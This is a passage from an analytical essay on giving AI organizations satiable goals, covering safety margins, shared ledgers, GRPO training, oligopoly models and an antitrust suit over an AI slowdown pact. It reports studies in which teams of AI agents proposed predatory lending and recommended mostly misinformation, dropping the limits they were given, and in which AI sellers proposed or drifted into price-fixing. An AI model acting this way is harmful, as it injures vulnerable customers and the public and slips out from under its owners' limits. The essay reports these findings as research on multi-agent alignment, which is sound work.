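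### Ten safety margins

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an owner wants a delivery firm to handle 100,000 parcels a week and is content with a 95 percent chance of success. The firm splits the target equally among ten depots, each run by one agent. Luck moves a depot's weekly result by a standard deviation of 3,000 parcels, independently of the other depots. An agent that wants to be 95 percent sure of delivering its 10,000 parcels needs capacity, in thousands, for

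$$10 + 1.64 \times 3 = 14.9$$

and the ten depots together have capacity for 149,000. If the firm had planned for the total instead, good luck at some depots would have offset bad luck at others, and it would have needed only

$$100 + 1.64 \times 3 \times \sqrt{10} = 116$$

No agent wanted more than its part, but the firm's safety margin is about three times what it needs. With $n$ depots of this kind, separate margins add up to $\sqrt{n}$ times a single pooled margin, so a firm with a hundred depots would build ten times the margin it needs.

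Extra layers of management make this worse. If the manager raises the total to 116,000 to be safe and then divides it among the ten depots, each depot adds its own margin to a target of 11,600, and the total rises to 165,000. If the manager requires all ten depots to succeed together in 95 percent of weeks, the total is even higher, about 177,000.

The saving from pooling depends on the depots having different luck. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two depots' results, the pooled total is

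$$100 + 1.64 \times 3 \times \sqrt{10 + 90\rho}$$

The amount needed is 126,000 at a correlation of 0.2, 137,000 at 0.5 and 149,000 at 1, where pooling saves nothing. Agents built on the same model may well make the same mistakes in the same week. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports that agents in a group generally took the same actions in the same situations, whereas different people would have varied more. A firm that runs ten copies of one model will therefore probably need more than 116,000.

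### One reserve and one count

The remedy is a shared reserve, somewhat larger than the 16,000 in the example because a depot in the north that has a lucky week can't deliver parcels waiting in the south. If each depot has capacity for 10,000 parcels and the firm keeps vans that can help any depot, the vans need capacity for about 22,000 to cover every shortfall in 95 percent of weeks. The total is then 122,000, still far below 149,000.

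The manager also has to stop penalizing a depot for a shortfall that the reserve covers, or the depot's agent will still build its own margin. But an agent that can always draw on the reserve has less reason to run its depot well, so someone needs to check why it needed the reserve.

A ceiling also needs a single count, because agents can each stay within the limit and still exceed it together. Suppose a firm may own at most 150 vans and has 140. Five purchasing agents each see room for ten more and order five. The firm ends up with 165 vans, although each order was within the limit on its own. To prevent this, the firm can require agents to reserve vans in one shared ledger before ordering them, and block any reservation that would bring the total above 150.

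Central control has drawbacks. Agents have to wait for the ledger, the whole firm stops if the ledger fails, and an agent trying to take more than its share has only one record to falsify. The manager of a shared reserve also depends on honest reports from the depots. In one set of experiments, Shen and colleagues found that hierarchies and hub-and-spoke teams, where messages pass through a central agent, produced business proposals that were slightly worse and slightly less ethical. Writing proposals is different from counting vans, though, so a firm could centralize the count and leave most other decisions to the depots.

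### What teams did with their instructions

Those experiments compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks where the most profitable solution harms somebody. In ten of them, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers modeled each client's request on a US agency's action against a company for something like discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the other two, a software team wrote a program. One program recommended 50 news articles from a collection that included fake news. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

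The consultancy consisted of managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. In the software team, a project manager assigned tickets to coding agents, which approved one another's work. Seven AI models graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria were adapted from Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models. Results on the software tasks were measured by either article views and the share of misinformation, or cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed.

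The table shows how far the teams' average scores were above or below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

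One of the largest gaps between single agents and teams came in a task where a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The bank noted that lower-income households and some minority communities brought in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, partly through late fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and suggested financial education and fairer loans. A team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes, refinancing their loans every 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. According to Shen and colleagues' own summary, single agents averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, and teams averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

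Single agents refused more often, and refusals get high ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the consultancy gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' work less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72. These raters were paid participants from an online platform, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

Shen and colleagues give two explanations based on the transcripts. First, a manager that splits up a task gives each agent a narrow problem, and any constraint the manager leaves out of the instructions tends to disappear. Second, agents that noticed a problem often failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software team, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

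The researchers also tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and found that structure mattered little and the choice of model mattered much more. Teams built on Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as those on Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-Mini's teams did worse business than its single agents, partly because they often formatted their emails incorrectly. The study was first titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the later change from "are" to "can be" fits these results better. These models all date from 2025, and a newer one might close the gap, as Opus 4.5 nearly did on two of the three kinds of task.

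### A 5 percent cap that became 88 percent

One run of the news task shows how a numerical limit can get lost. The instructions asked for as many views as possible, with a target of 5 million, and capped misinformation at 5 percent of the 50 recommended articles. The team's own documentation set the cap at 20 percent. The agent that wrote the ranking program then gave each article a priority of

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

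so an article that was certainly false went to the top of the list. This formula would make sense in a tool that flags articles for a human to check, which may be how the mistake arose. Of the team's 50 recommendations, 88 percent were misinformation, and they drew 4.1 million views. Shen and colleagues attribute the result to different agents writing the documentation and the program without seeing each other's work.

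A single agent given the same instructions ranked articles lower if they were likely to be false, but it too missed both targets, with 20 percent misinformation and 2.7 million views. Shen and colleagues had deliberately made the two goals incompatible, and a team might respect a limit more reliably if it could also reach its main goal. The instructions also asked for the "absolute highest" number of views, so the study tests whether agents respect a limit while pursuing an open-ended goal, which is harder than reaching a fixed amount and stopping.

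Even so, an owner shouldn't rely on a limit that exists only in the instructions to the top agent. Each time an agent rewrites the task for another, it can drop or change the limit, and a reviewer that never saw the original task can't check the work against it. It is safer to check the limit where the results come together, as the ledger does for vans. The news team could have had a separate program test the final list before release, but the program would have needed a reliable way to recognize false articles, which is harder than counting vans.

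### Ranking the agents against one another

A manager can bring back a relative objective inside a firm whose goal is bounded. Suppose the ten depots reach the firm's target of 100,000 parcels, and the manager gives next year's new vans to the two that delivered the most. The other eight then have a reason to expand, although the owner wants nothing more from any of them.

Some human firms rate employees relative to one another. Under Jack Welch, General Electric rated 20 percent of its staff as top performers each year and fired the bottom 10 percent. *Cut to the Curve* studied a similar system in 2016 at a pharmaceutical company with 6,740 employees. The company tried to limit top ratings to 20 percent of staff, but managers nominated about 26 percent. Executives then downgraded 251 of the 1,774 nominees, whose ratings the year before had been much the same as those of the people who kept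 the top rating. Downgraded employees were at least 34 percent more likely to quit, even though their bonuses averaged about $40,500, against $29,400 for the top-rated, and their managers assured them that their careers were safe. With a fixed standard, the company could have given all 1,774 the top rating.

Ranking can also raise output. In the experiment in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, workers produced 6 to 12 percent more when supervisors had to give them different grades than when supervisors could grade freely. The effect was less clear among people who had already worked under free grading, and forced grades did harm once workers had a simple way to sabotage one another. The participants worked individually, as Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) point out, so there was little cooperation to lose. Agents that share code, data and vans have more cooperation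 to lose and more chances to sabotage one another.

A ranking can make people compete even when it carries no reward. In a laboratory study quoted by the Center for the Study of The Great Ideas (2020), students and experienced managers who received ranking feedback gave up guaranteed money to improve a rank that had no financial value. According to the Center for Positive Organizations, showing people's helpful contributions alongside their rank can counteract the loss of cooperation from ranking. This evidence may not apply to AI agents, which may not respond to status as people do.

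Companies recently ranked employees by how much AI they used. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded employees for using more tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). Costs rose across companies that encouraged heavy use, without a similar rise in productivity. By June 2026, Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Such a ranking is especially wasteful because it rewards employees for consuming a resource, whatever they produce with it. An AI organization that ranked its agents by how much computing power they used would have the same problem, and its agents could probably raise their consumption faster than people can.

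As with separate firms, a manager can still compare depots to see which one needs help from the reserve, as long as no reward depends on their rank.

### Training by comparison, with a pass mark

Developers of language models use a method that shows how comparison can work without a permanent contest. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the better attempts more likely in future. Each attempt gets a score

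$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a share $p$ of attempts passing, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that the scores simplify to

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For a group of eight attempts, this gives:

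| Attempts that pass | Score of each pass | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The comparison adjusts for difficulty, much as relative evaluation adjusts for a bad week, so a pass counts for more on a hard task than on an easy one. But whether one attempt passes doesn't depend on the others, so all eight can pass, and the goal is jointly satiable for each task. When all eight pass, every score is zero, and the only thing still driving learning on that task is what *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) calls the KL term, a separate penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Training continues even after a model becomes good, because a model that passes 95 percent of the time still fails at least once in about a third of its groups of eight attempts.

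All scores are also zero when all eight attempts fail. As with the peer index, comparison alone can't distinguish a group that has done enough from one that has achieved nothing. *DAPO* (2025) discards both kinds of group and samples more tasks until every group in the batch includes passes and failures. A finished task then drops out, but the developer keeps training the model on unfinished ones. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), more tasks drop out as training goes on because every attempt passes, though some still have mixed results.

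Training can also continue after every attempt passes if the developer stops comparing attempts with each other. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each pass +1 and each failure −1, regardless of the other results in the group. In groups of four attempts at school math problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 25.5 to 73.8 percent, while a version of GRPO reached only 28.4 percent. With eight attempts per group, the gap was smaller, at 85.8 against 81.7 percent. The fixed scores helped because the model still learns from them when a whole group fails, but they also keep reinforcing answers when a whole group passes. In a logged training run with the GRPO version, every attempt failed in 55 percent of groups and every attempt passed in only 14.5 percent. A developer could therefore probably keep much of the gain by using the fixed −1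 when all attempts fail and giving no score when all pass.

### When one attempt has to lose

A pass mark is harder to set for open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, let an AI judge score each attempt on its own and found that, as the model improved, the scores bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The differences were then no larger than the judge's own inconsistency. Their solution was to make the attempts compete in a knockout tournament. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of tournament and converts an attempt's place into a reward:

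$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N - 1}$$

where the best of $N$ attempts has rank 0. The best attempt always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0. With eight attempts, the GRPO formula turns these rewards into scores of +1.53 and −1.53, whether the attempts are all poor or all excellent. The pressure to improve therefore never fades, even after every plan is good enough for the traveler.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards from such contests can't show whether training has finished, because each attempt's competitors keep changing. They rely instead on a separate test of research reports, where their best tournament scored 55.1, against 50.7 for the best method that used absolute scores. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because some versions of the tournament did worse than that method and the same AI model judged both the training and the test.

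This matters less in training than in a running organization, because the developer decides when training ends. The attempts also can't sabotage one another, and training a model by tournament doesn't necessarily give it the goal of beating others. To set a target that every attempt can meet, a developer could keep the competitor fixed, as Japan does with its most efficient refrigerator. ArenaRL already compares each attempt with a reference attempt to decide the pairings, but the model being trained produces that reference, so the reference improves as the model does. If the developer instead kept one good reference plan for each task and passed every attempt that the judge preferred to it, all eight attempts could pass, and the model would then stop learning from that task.

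## Can an organization with a satiable goal survive among rivals without one?

An organization with a satiable goal can survive among rivals that always want more if it covers its costs and keeps them from rising far above its rivals' costs. It will probably lose market share, and it may earn less than it would with an aggressive goal. In a standard economic model, an owner loses money by converting to a satiable goal alone, but owners gain if they convert together. Customers then pay higher prices, which is one reason competition law normally forbids owners to agree to convert.

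### Why owners choose aggressive goals

An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by telling the organization to pursue a goal other than profit. John Vickers showed this in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the idea in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

Suppose only two firms deliver parcels in a city. Each chooses how many to deliver, and the price adjusts until customers want exactly that many:

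$$P = a - (q_1 + q_2)$$

Each parcel costs $c$ to deliver. To put numbers on this, measure $q$ in hundreds of thousands of parcels a week, and let $a$ be 5 dollars and $c$ 2 dollars. A firm that seeks profit does best by delivering

$$q_1 = \frac{a - c - q_2}{2}$$

so it delivers half a parcel less for every parcel its rival adds. If both firms seek profit, each delivers 100,000 parcels at a price of 3 dollars.

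Now the first owner changes the firm's goal to include a bonus for every parcel. The bonus is only a score, so the owner pays nothing, but the firm acts as though parcels were cheaper to deliver. A profit-seeking rival that knows about the bonus responds by delivering fewer parcels. The best bonus for the first owner is 75 cents, which raises the firm's deliveries to 150,000 parcels and cuts the rival's to 75,000. But the second owner can add a bonus too, and when each owner's bonus is the best reply to the other's, both are 60 cents.

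The profits in this table are multiples of $(a-c)^2$, which in the example is $900,000 a week:

| Goals | Parcels delivered | Price | Profit, first firm | Profit, second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seek profit | 100,000 and 100,000 | $3.00 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| First has a 75-cent bonus, second seeks profit | 150,000 and 75,000 | $2.75 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both have a 60-cent bonus | 120,000 and 120,000 | $2.60 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
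| First seeks profit, second keeps its 60-cent bonus | 80,000 and 140,000 | $2.80 | 0.071 | 0.124 |

Two owners with aggressive firms therefore earn $72,000 a week each. If one drops the bonus, that owner's profit falls to $64,000 and the other's rises to $112,000. If both drop it, each earns $100,000.

An instruction to beat the rival works like a large bonus. A firm that maximizes its own profit minus its rival's delivers 150,000 parcels, however many its rival delivers. Against a profit-seeking rival, it earns the 0.125 shown in the table and the rival earns 0.063. If both firms have this goal, they deliver 300,000 parcels together, the price falls to 2 dollars, and neither makes a profit.

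The argument works only if the rival knows the firm's goal and believes it will last. A secret bonus only makes the firm deliver too much. The owner of an AI organization could perhaps make its goal more believable by letting rivals inspect its instructions, but the owner can also rewrite them quickly. The type of competition also matters. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners do better with managers who are less eager to sell, because a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own.

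### How a rival responds to a cap

Plain profit-seeking is still insatiable. A cap on output goes further, and a profit-seeking rival responds by expanding:

| First firm's cap | Rival delivers | Price | Profit, first firm | Profit, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $3.00 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 75,000 | 112,500 | $3.13 | 0.094 | 0.141 |
| 50,000 | 125,000 | $3.25 | 0.069 | 0.174 |

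The rival makes up half of whatever the capped firm gives up, and four profit-seeking rivals would make up 80 percent. In India, smaller payment apps similarly gained the share that PhonePe and Google Pay lost. An owner who caps one firm to slow a whole industry will mostly shift growth to its rivals.

A firm with a fixed target also has an advantage over a profit-seeking firm because it doesn't cut its deliveries when a rival expands. In the earlier example, two aggressive firms earned $72,000 each. Suppose the first owner replaces the bonus with a target of exactly 100,000 parcels, while the rival keeps its 60-cent bonus and delivers 130,000. The price is then $2.70, and the first firm earns $70,000. That is only $2,000 less than before, and $6,000 more than a profit-seeking firm would earn in its place.

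The rival now earns $91,000, but its owner could earn $100,000 by dropping the bonus, because aggression is profitable only if the other firm gives way. If both owners choose fixed targets, each does best with 100,000 parcels, and both earn the higher profits in the first row without any agreement. In this model, the size of the target costs the owner more money than its being satiable does. A target of 150,000 parcels is also satiable, and it earns the full 0.125 against a profit-seeking rival.

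A rival that insists on beating the capped firm is more dangerous. It delivers 150,000 parcels a week and cuts the capped firm's profit to $50,000, although its owner also earns less than if it sought profit. It would have to deliver more than 200,000 to push the price below cost. At 220,000, the capped firm loses $20,000 a week and the rival loses $44,000. A rival with patient investors might accept such losses for a while, so a capped firm needs reserves to outlast it.

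### Survival takes less than maximum profit

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms survive in the market if they make a profit, whether through calculation, imitation or luck. A firm doesn't have to earn as much as possible, only to do well enough against its actual competitors. By this argument, an organization with a satiable goal can survive only while its competitors aren't too much better.

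A rival's growth isn't necessarily a threat. Suppose demand in the city rises, raising $a$ from 5 to 8 dollars. If one firm stays at 100,000 parcels, its profit-seeking rival expands to 250,000. The first firm's share falls from 50 to 29 percent, but its profit rises from $100,000 to $250,000 a week because the price goes up.

Rivals' falling costs are a bigger threat. If demand stays the same and the rival learns to deliver a parcel for $1 instead of $2, it expands to 150,000 parcels and the price falls to $2.50. The capped firm's margin is then 50 cents a parcel, or $50,000 a week, and if it has to pay more than that for its depots and software, it will eventually close. An organization can stop growing, but it has to keep becoming more efficient as long as its rivals do. Its owner can set it a fixed schedule of cost targets or let its costs exceed its rivals' by some amount. The second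 option brings back a relative target, with the weaknesses described earlier.

Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner make the stronger claim in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) that, after a very long time, almost all surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate and it fails when it runs out of cash. An owner who wants the most valuable stream of dividends withdraws any cash above a certain level, so the firm has only a limited reserve and a long enough run of bad luck is certain to exhaust it eventually. Firms that pay out less have some chance of surviving forever.

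The AI-run shop from the discussion of targets, which earns an average of $5,000 a year more than it owes its owner, gives an idea of the size of this effect. If the shop starts with $25,000 and keeps every surplus, it has at most about a 14 percent chance of ever failing. If the owner instead withdraws everything above a reserve of $B$ thousand dollars, failure is certain, and the average time until it happens is roughly

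$$\frac{e^{0.08B} - 1}{0.4} - \frac{B}{5} \ \text{years}$$

which is 11 years for a reserve of $25,000, 124 years for $50,000 and about 7,400 years for $100,000.

Dutta and Radner's result therefore only partly supports the case for satiable goals. It refutes the idea that competition leaves only profit maximizers, but the firms it favors keep saving, and an organization that stops at a fixed reserve also fails eventually. In practice, a moderate reserve is enough as long as the organization's random gains and losses roughly follow a bell curve and its average surplus doesn't shrink.

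### Do firms that chase market share do better?

Many managers seem willing to give up profit in order to beat a competitor. Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, ran experiments with 1,016 people, most of them MBA students with work experience. In the basic version, participants chose a price for a new product. A low price would earn their company 40 million dollars over five years, and a high price would earn it 80 million. Some also learned what a competitor would earn:

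| Version | Competitor's profit at the low price | Competitor's profit at the high price | Participants who chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor mentioned | – | – | 14% |
| Low price harms the competitor | −$100 million | $40 million | 34% |
| Only the low price beats the competitor | $20 million | $160 million | 60% |

Participants may have thought that weakening a competitor would raise later profits. To test this, Armstrong and Collopy asked them to judge past performance instead. A company was selling one of two divisions, which had drawn almost equal offers, and participants chose which division's manager to keep. Of 167 people, 43 percent kept the manager who had earned less but had done better against a competitor. These choices were hypothetical and made in a classroom, but an older experiment that Armstrong and Collopy cite, by Messick and Thorngate, paid people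 according to their scores. About a third made the competitive choice when they saw only their own earnings. When they also saw the other player's earnings, the figure rose to almost 90 percent in the last 20 rounds. If AI agents react the same way, their owner has another reason not to show them rivals' results.

Armstrong and Collopy also studied 20 large US companies whose executives had explained their pricing goals to an economist around 1950. They rated each company's goals on a scale from 1 (only high profit) to 11 (only increasing market share). Companies with higher ratings tended to have lower returns on assets in each of four nine-year periods from 1947 to 1982, with correlations between −0.37 and −0.45. All four companies that aimed only at profit survived to 1994, whereas four of the six that aimed only at market share failed.

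This evidence is weaker than it looks. The companies came from different industries, and supermarkets and steel mills may earn less on their assets than chemical companies. The correlation was already −0.54 in 1938–46, before the interviews. Armstrong and Collopy use that figure to argue that poor results in the 1950s did not drive companies to chase share, but the correlation would look the same if some industries had always been less profitable. Their definition of failure is also broad enough to include Gulf, an oil company that a competitor bought, although Gulf earned a higher return in 1974–82 than Alcoa, one of the four survivors.

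The comparison also does not test Vickers's argument that an aggressive firm will earn more than a passive rival in the same market. In the delivery model, an industry full of aggressive firms earns little, even though each would earn still less by converting alone. Comparisons within an industry are more useful. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1989 study by Anterasian and Graham of 42 firms in cyclical industries. Firms that lost market share during booms tended to be more profitable over the whole cycle than competitors that gained it. A firm with a size cap would behave much like the firms that lost share.

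In their follow-up paper, *Competitor Oriented Objectives*, Armstrong and Green address the most common reply, that larger market shares go with larger profits. Across 276 estimates from 48 studies, a 10 percent larger share went with about 2 percent more profit on average. They answer that better products increase both share and profit, so the correlation doesn't show that pursuing share raises profit. They also conclude that evidence published after 1996 supports the earlier findings, but Armstrong is an author of both papers, so their conclusion isn't an independent check.

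All of this evidence compares market share with profit, and Armstrong and Collopy recommend maximizing profit, which is not a satiable goal. Of the 20 companies, Kennecott, a copper producer that aimed for stability, came closest to having one. It had the third-highest return in 1947–55 and one of the lowest after 1974, and an oil company bought it in 1981. One company's record isn't enough to settle the question. Armstrong and Collopy also needed a coding rule for companies that capped their own market share, such as by staying under 20 percent, so voluntary share caps are not a new idea.

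### What conversion costs customers

Customers benefit when firms compete aggressively. When both owners in the delivery model drop their bonuses, the price rises from $2.60 to $3.00 and the two firms together deliver 40,000 fewer parcels a week. The firms gain $56,000 a week between them, and customers lose $88,000, counting both the higher price and the parcels they no longer send. If the owners instead cap both firms at 75,000 parcels, each firm earns 0.125 and the price is $3.50, the same as a monopolist would charge, so two size caps that look modest can do as much damage as a cartel.

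Carl Lundgren proposed relative goals as a protection against cartels in *Using Relative Profit Incentives to Prevent Collusion* (1996). If each firm cares only about its lead over the other, its payoff is

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (P - c)(q_1 - q_2)$$

When both firms deliver the same amount, each firm's relative profit is zero at any price. Neither gains from raising the price together, so they have no reason to form a cartel. An owner who converts a firm from relative profit to ordinary profit removes this protection against collusion. In the delivery model, each profit-seeking firm could gain $12,500 a week by joining a cartel.

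A ceiling on profit can restore the protection if it is low enough. Suppose each firm's goal counts profit only up to $100,000 a week. Both firms reach that amount by competing normally at a price of $3.00, so raising the price to $3.50 would gain them nothing. But if the ceiling is $110,000, they can both reach it only by restricting output. An owner who wants to protect customers should therefore cap profit at what ordinary competition would provide, or set an output threshold high enough to serve the market well, since a low cap on parcels would harm customers.

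Agents in Vending-Bench Arena proposed price-fixing by email, but recent experiments suggest that AI sellers can arrive at high prices without discussing them. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models ran firms that chose how much to produce, as in the delivery model, and how much to invest in cutting their costs. The models saw their own past decisions, total output, and the resulting prices and profits. They produced less than the competitive amount, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level. (The paper's abstract gives 200 percent above that level, which would be three times as high.) The same models made nearly optimal decisions against opponents that followed simple rules, so they probably hadn't just failed to work out how much to produce.

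When Deshpande and Jacobson made only the few largest firms choose the output that maximized their own profit, given what the other firms had done, prices fell back to the competitive level. This result makes partial regulation look promising, although their rule restored competition and did not limit growth.

Seemingly minor design choices can matter as much as the goal. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set one price each period after reading everyone's full price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that revised a range of prices every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved toward competitive prices. The two designs differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

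High prices are also not proof of collusion. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a 1962 experiment with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, each told to maximize profit, traded over five rounds in a market where the competitive outcome was six trades at $2.00. People came close to this outcome, but none of the three models fully did, and the smallest came closest. GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round because its agents kept improving their offers a cent at a time without closing a deal. Some apparent collusion in other studies may be bad trading of this kind.

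The agents in these experiments sought their own profit, so the results suggest what might happen after an owner drops a relative goal, but they don't show what dropping it changes. By Lundgren's argument, the same agents would cut prices if told to maximize their lead over a rival. Rerunning Deshpande and Jacobson's market experiment with that goal, and again with a ceiling on profit, would be an easy way to find out.

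### Who could impose the conversion

A single owner can convert an organization without anyone's permission. In the delivery model, this costs between $2,000 and $8,000 a week out of $72,000, depending on whether the owner chooses a well-placed fixed target or plain profit-seeking. An owner with a comfortable margin might accept that cost, but one whose investors expect a leading position will find it harder. The cost could be much higher where being first brings lasting advantages, which the model leaves out.

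A regulator can limit every firm at once, so that no firm loses by going first. Naval treaties did this for governments. The regulator still has to protect customers, which again favors a cap on profit over a cap on output. But firms may then inflate their costs to hide profit. The regulator also can't limit rivals abroad, which will expand as the uncapped delivery firm did.

Competitors could agree to adopt bounded goals, but in the United States an agreement between competitors to limit output or divide a market normally violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a safety rationale does not automatically excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

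On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of this kind, seeking triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs cite public statements and press reports but no internal documents, and they don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

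According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs say they lost money because subscribers pay partly for ongoing improvements and get less for the same price if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly. The plaintiffs concede that this hasn't yet shown up in any product, since the alleged agreement is so recent. As of October 3, the companies had not responded to the complaint and no court had ruled. The companies' responses were due by October 15, and the first case conference was scheduled for December 23.

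The companies had stated part of their position before the lawsuit. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's as a sign that they went ahead anyway. The companies' lawyers could answer that publicly supporting an essay does not amount to agreeing to limit output. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law already gives AI companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

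*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. But in July, senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the employees are right, the plaintiffs would leave companies only the option of slowing down alone, which puts a company at a disadvantage under the delivery model. The plaintiffs can reply that the same pressure gives customers better products. Neither side is arguing about satiable goals, however, since companies that agree on a slower pace may all still want to be first.

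Competitors could also ask the government for an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt in Congress. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors to debate another argument against an exemption, that existing antitrust principles can already identify genuine safety cooperation.

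Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or a federal agency for regulation. A government limit on every company would avoid the accusation of a private agreement, but President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation.
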